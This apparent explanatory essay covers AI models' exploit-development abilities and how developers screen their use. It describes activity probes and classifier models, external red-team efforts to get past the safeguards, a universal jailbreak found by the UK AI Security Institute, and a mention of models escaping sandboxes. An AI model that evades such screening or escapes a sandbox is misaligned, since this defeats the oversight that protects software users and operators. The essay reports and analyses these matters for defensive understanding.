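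On CyScenarioBench, for example, Opus 5.5 scored 67.6%, Mythos 5.1 61.7% and Opus 5 53.0%, according to the Japanese news report *Anthropic「Claude Opus 5.5」公開 GPT-6 Astra・Opus 5との性能比較、サイバー能力と安全対策を整理* (三村, 2026). In the July card, Opus 5 scored only 33.7% on nine challenges selected from the same benchmark. Because the model was the same, the test must have changed, so scores from the two dates can't be put in one ranking. The order of the models within each comparison is more reliable than any single percentage.

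How Opus 5.5 caught up is less clear. The card's executive summary does not mention security training, and the model's security scores alone can't show whether it had any. If it had none, general progress was enough to bring an Opus model up to the level of Mythos 5.1, and a better reasoner either didn't need the techniques that Opus 5 lacked or could work them out. That would be a reason not to rely on a missing skill-specific part. If Anthropic did train it on security tasks, the change from Opus 5 would suggest that such training adds a great deal, which would make the specific-part hypothesis more plausible.

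Opus 5.5's general abilities improved along with its security skills, which makes the first explanation plausible. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the model performs at the level of Fable 5.1, the publicly available counterpart of Mythos 5.1, on most work. But Opus 5 also matched Mythos 5 in general ability and still fell behind at exploit development, so matching a model's general ability is evidently not always enough to match its skill at exploits.

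Under either explanation, the timing matters to a developer who hoped to keep a model safe by leaving out security training. Opus 5.5 caught up with the best Mythos model about five and a half months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and two months after Opus 5. A model can stay behind the frontier and still pass the level at which it becomes dangerous. The chess models also suggest this, since their deficit widened while the skill took less training to relearn. In May, Cheng and colleagues expected models as capable as Mythos Preview to become widely available within 6 to 12 months. By September, the public could use Opus 5.5, although its safeguards kept much of its security skill out of reach.

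In October, Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) described an unreleased research model that had built five multi-step attacks on widely used software, including browsers and operating systems. In November, Anthropic released Mythos 5.2, which it says is better at finding vulnerabilities (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*).

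### Why developers screen by activity

A company that can't reliably keep exploit development out of a model can still control how people use the model. Anthropic checks all traffic to Opus 5 in two stages. A probe, a small detector that reads the model's internal activations, looks for signs of harmful security work. Anything suspicious goes to a separate language model trained for the purpose, and the system uses both results to decide whether to block the exchange. Anthropic weighted the training examples towards long tasks in which the model works on its own, because these could enable large-scale abuse.

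Anthropic sorts security activities by whether they help attackers or defenders more. Blocking every conversation about security would be simpler, but it would deny help to the people who repair software. Anthropic counts secure programming, repairing known flaws, responding to an attack and looking for flaws in source code as harmless. For ordinary users, the system blocks exploit generation, penetration testing and searching for flaws in compiled programs.

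This division lets Anthropic offer the public the part of the skill at which Opus 5 nearly equals Mythos 5, while withholding the part that turns a flaw into an attack. The weights do not change, so all the component abilities stay available for other work. On a sample of security conversations, Opus 5's system blocked far less defensive programming than Fable 5's did and caught nearly as many harmful requests.

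A model that can find flaws but not exploit them is less useful to defenders. A working exploit proves that a suspected flaw is real, and Epoch AI thinks this is partly why Mythos Preview raises fewer false alarms than earlier models. A model that can't develop exploits may leave programmers with more reports to check by hand. Removing the skill from the weights would take it away from every user, whereas a screening system can make exceptions for defenders whose identity the company has verified.

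Screening also blocks some harmless requests and misses some harmful ones. Anthropic gave Opus 5.5 a wider safety margin because it is so capable, and this blocks more harmless work until the company can make the screening more accurate. 三村 reports that many security requests to Opus 5.5 now go to the older Opus 4.8. A user who asks for an exploit would then get, at most, help from Opus 4.8, which completed 2 exploits on ExploitBench.

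Safeguards can also fail by letting an attack through. Outside testers tried to get Opus 5 to complete a set of harmful example tasks despite its safeguards. Trajectory Labs worked for about 100 hours and completed one task, using prompts tailored to it. 10a Labs worked for about 16 hours and completed none, and an automated attacker from Gray Swan failed at every task after 150 attempts on each. GPT-5.5's safeguards did worse in an earlier test. The Decoder reports that the UK AI Security Institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak, a single method of bypassing the safeguards that worked on every malicious security request the Institute tried. OpenAI then updated the system, but the Institute could not confirm how well the final version resisted attacks.

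Anyone who gets past a model's safeguards can use its full exploit-development skill. Little about the model has to change to make that skill available. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version for approved defenders, mainly to be more permissive about security tasks and did not intend it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5. Opus 5.5 also depends heavily on its screening. In Anthropic's tests of models working as agents without those extra protections, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model.

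As cheaper models improve, they need the same protection. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was the first model in Anthropic's mid-priced Sonnet line with such safeguards, according to *Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 5.5 with the cyber limits it reserved* (Constantin, 2026). Some models with public weights, whose use no company can screen, can already develop exploits too. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports a test for Epoch AI in which the open model GLM 5.3 could turn published Firefox fixes into working exploits before users had received the update. It did this for six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each.
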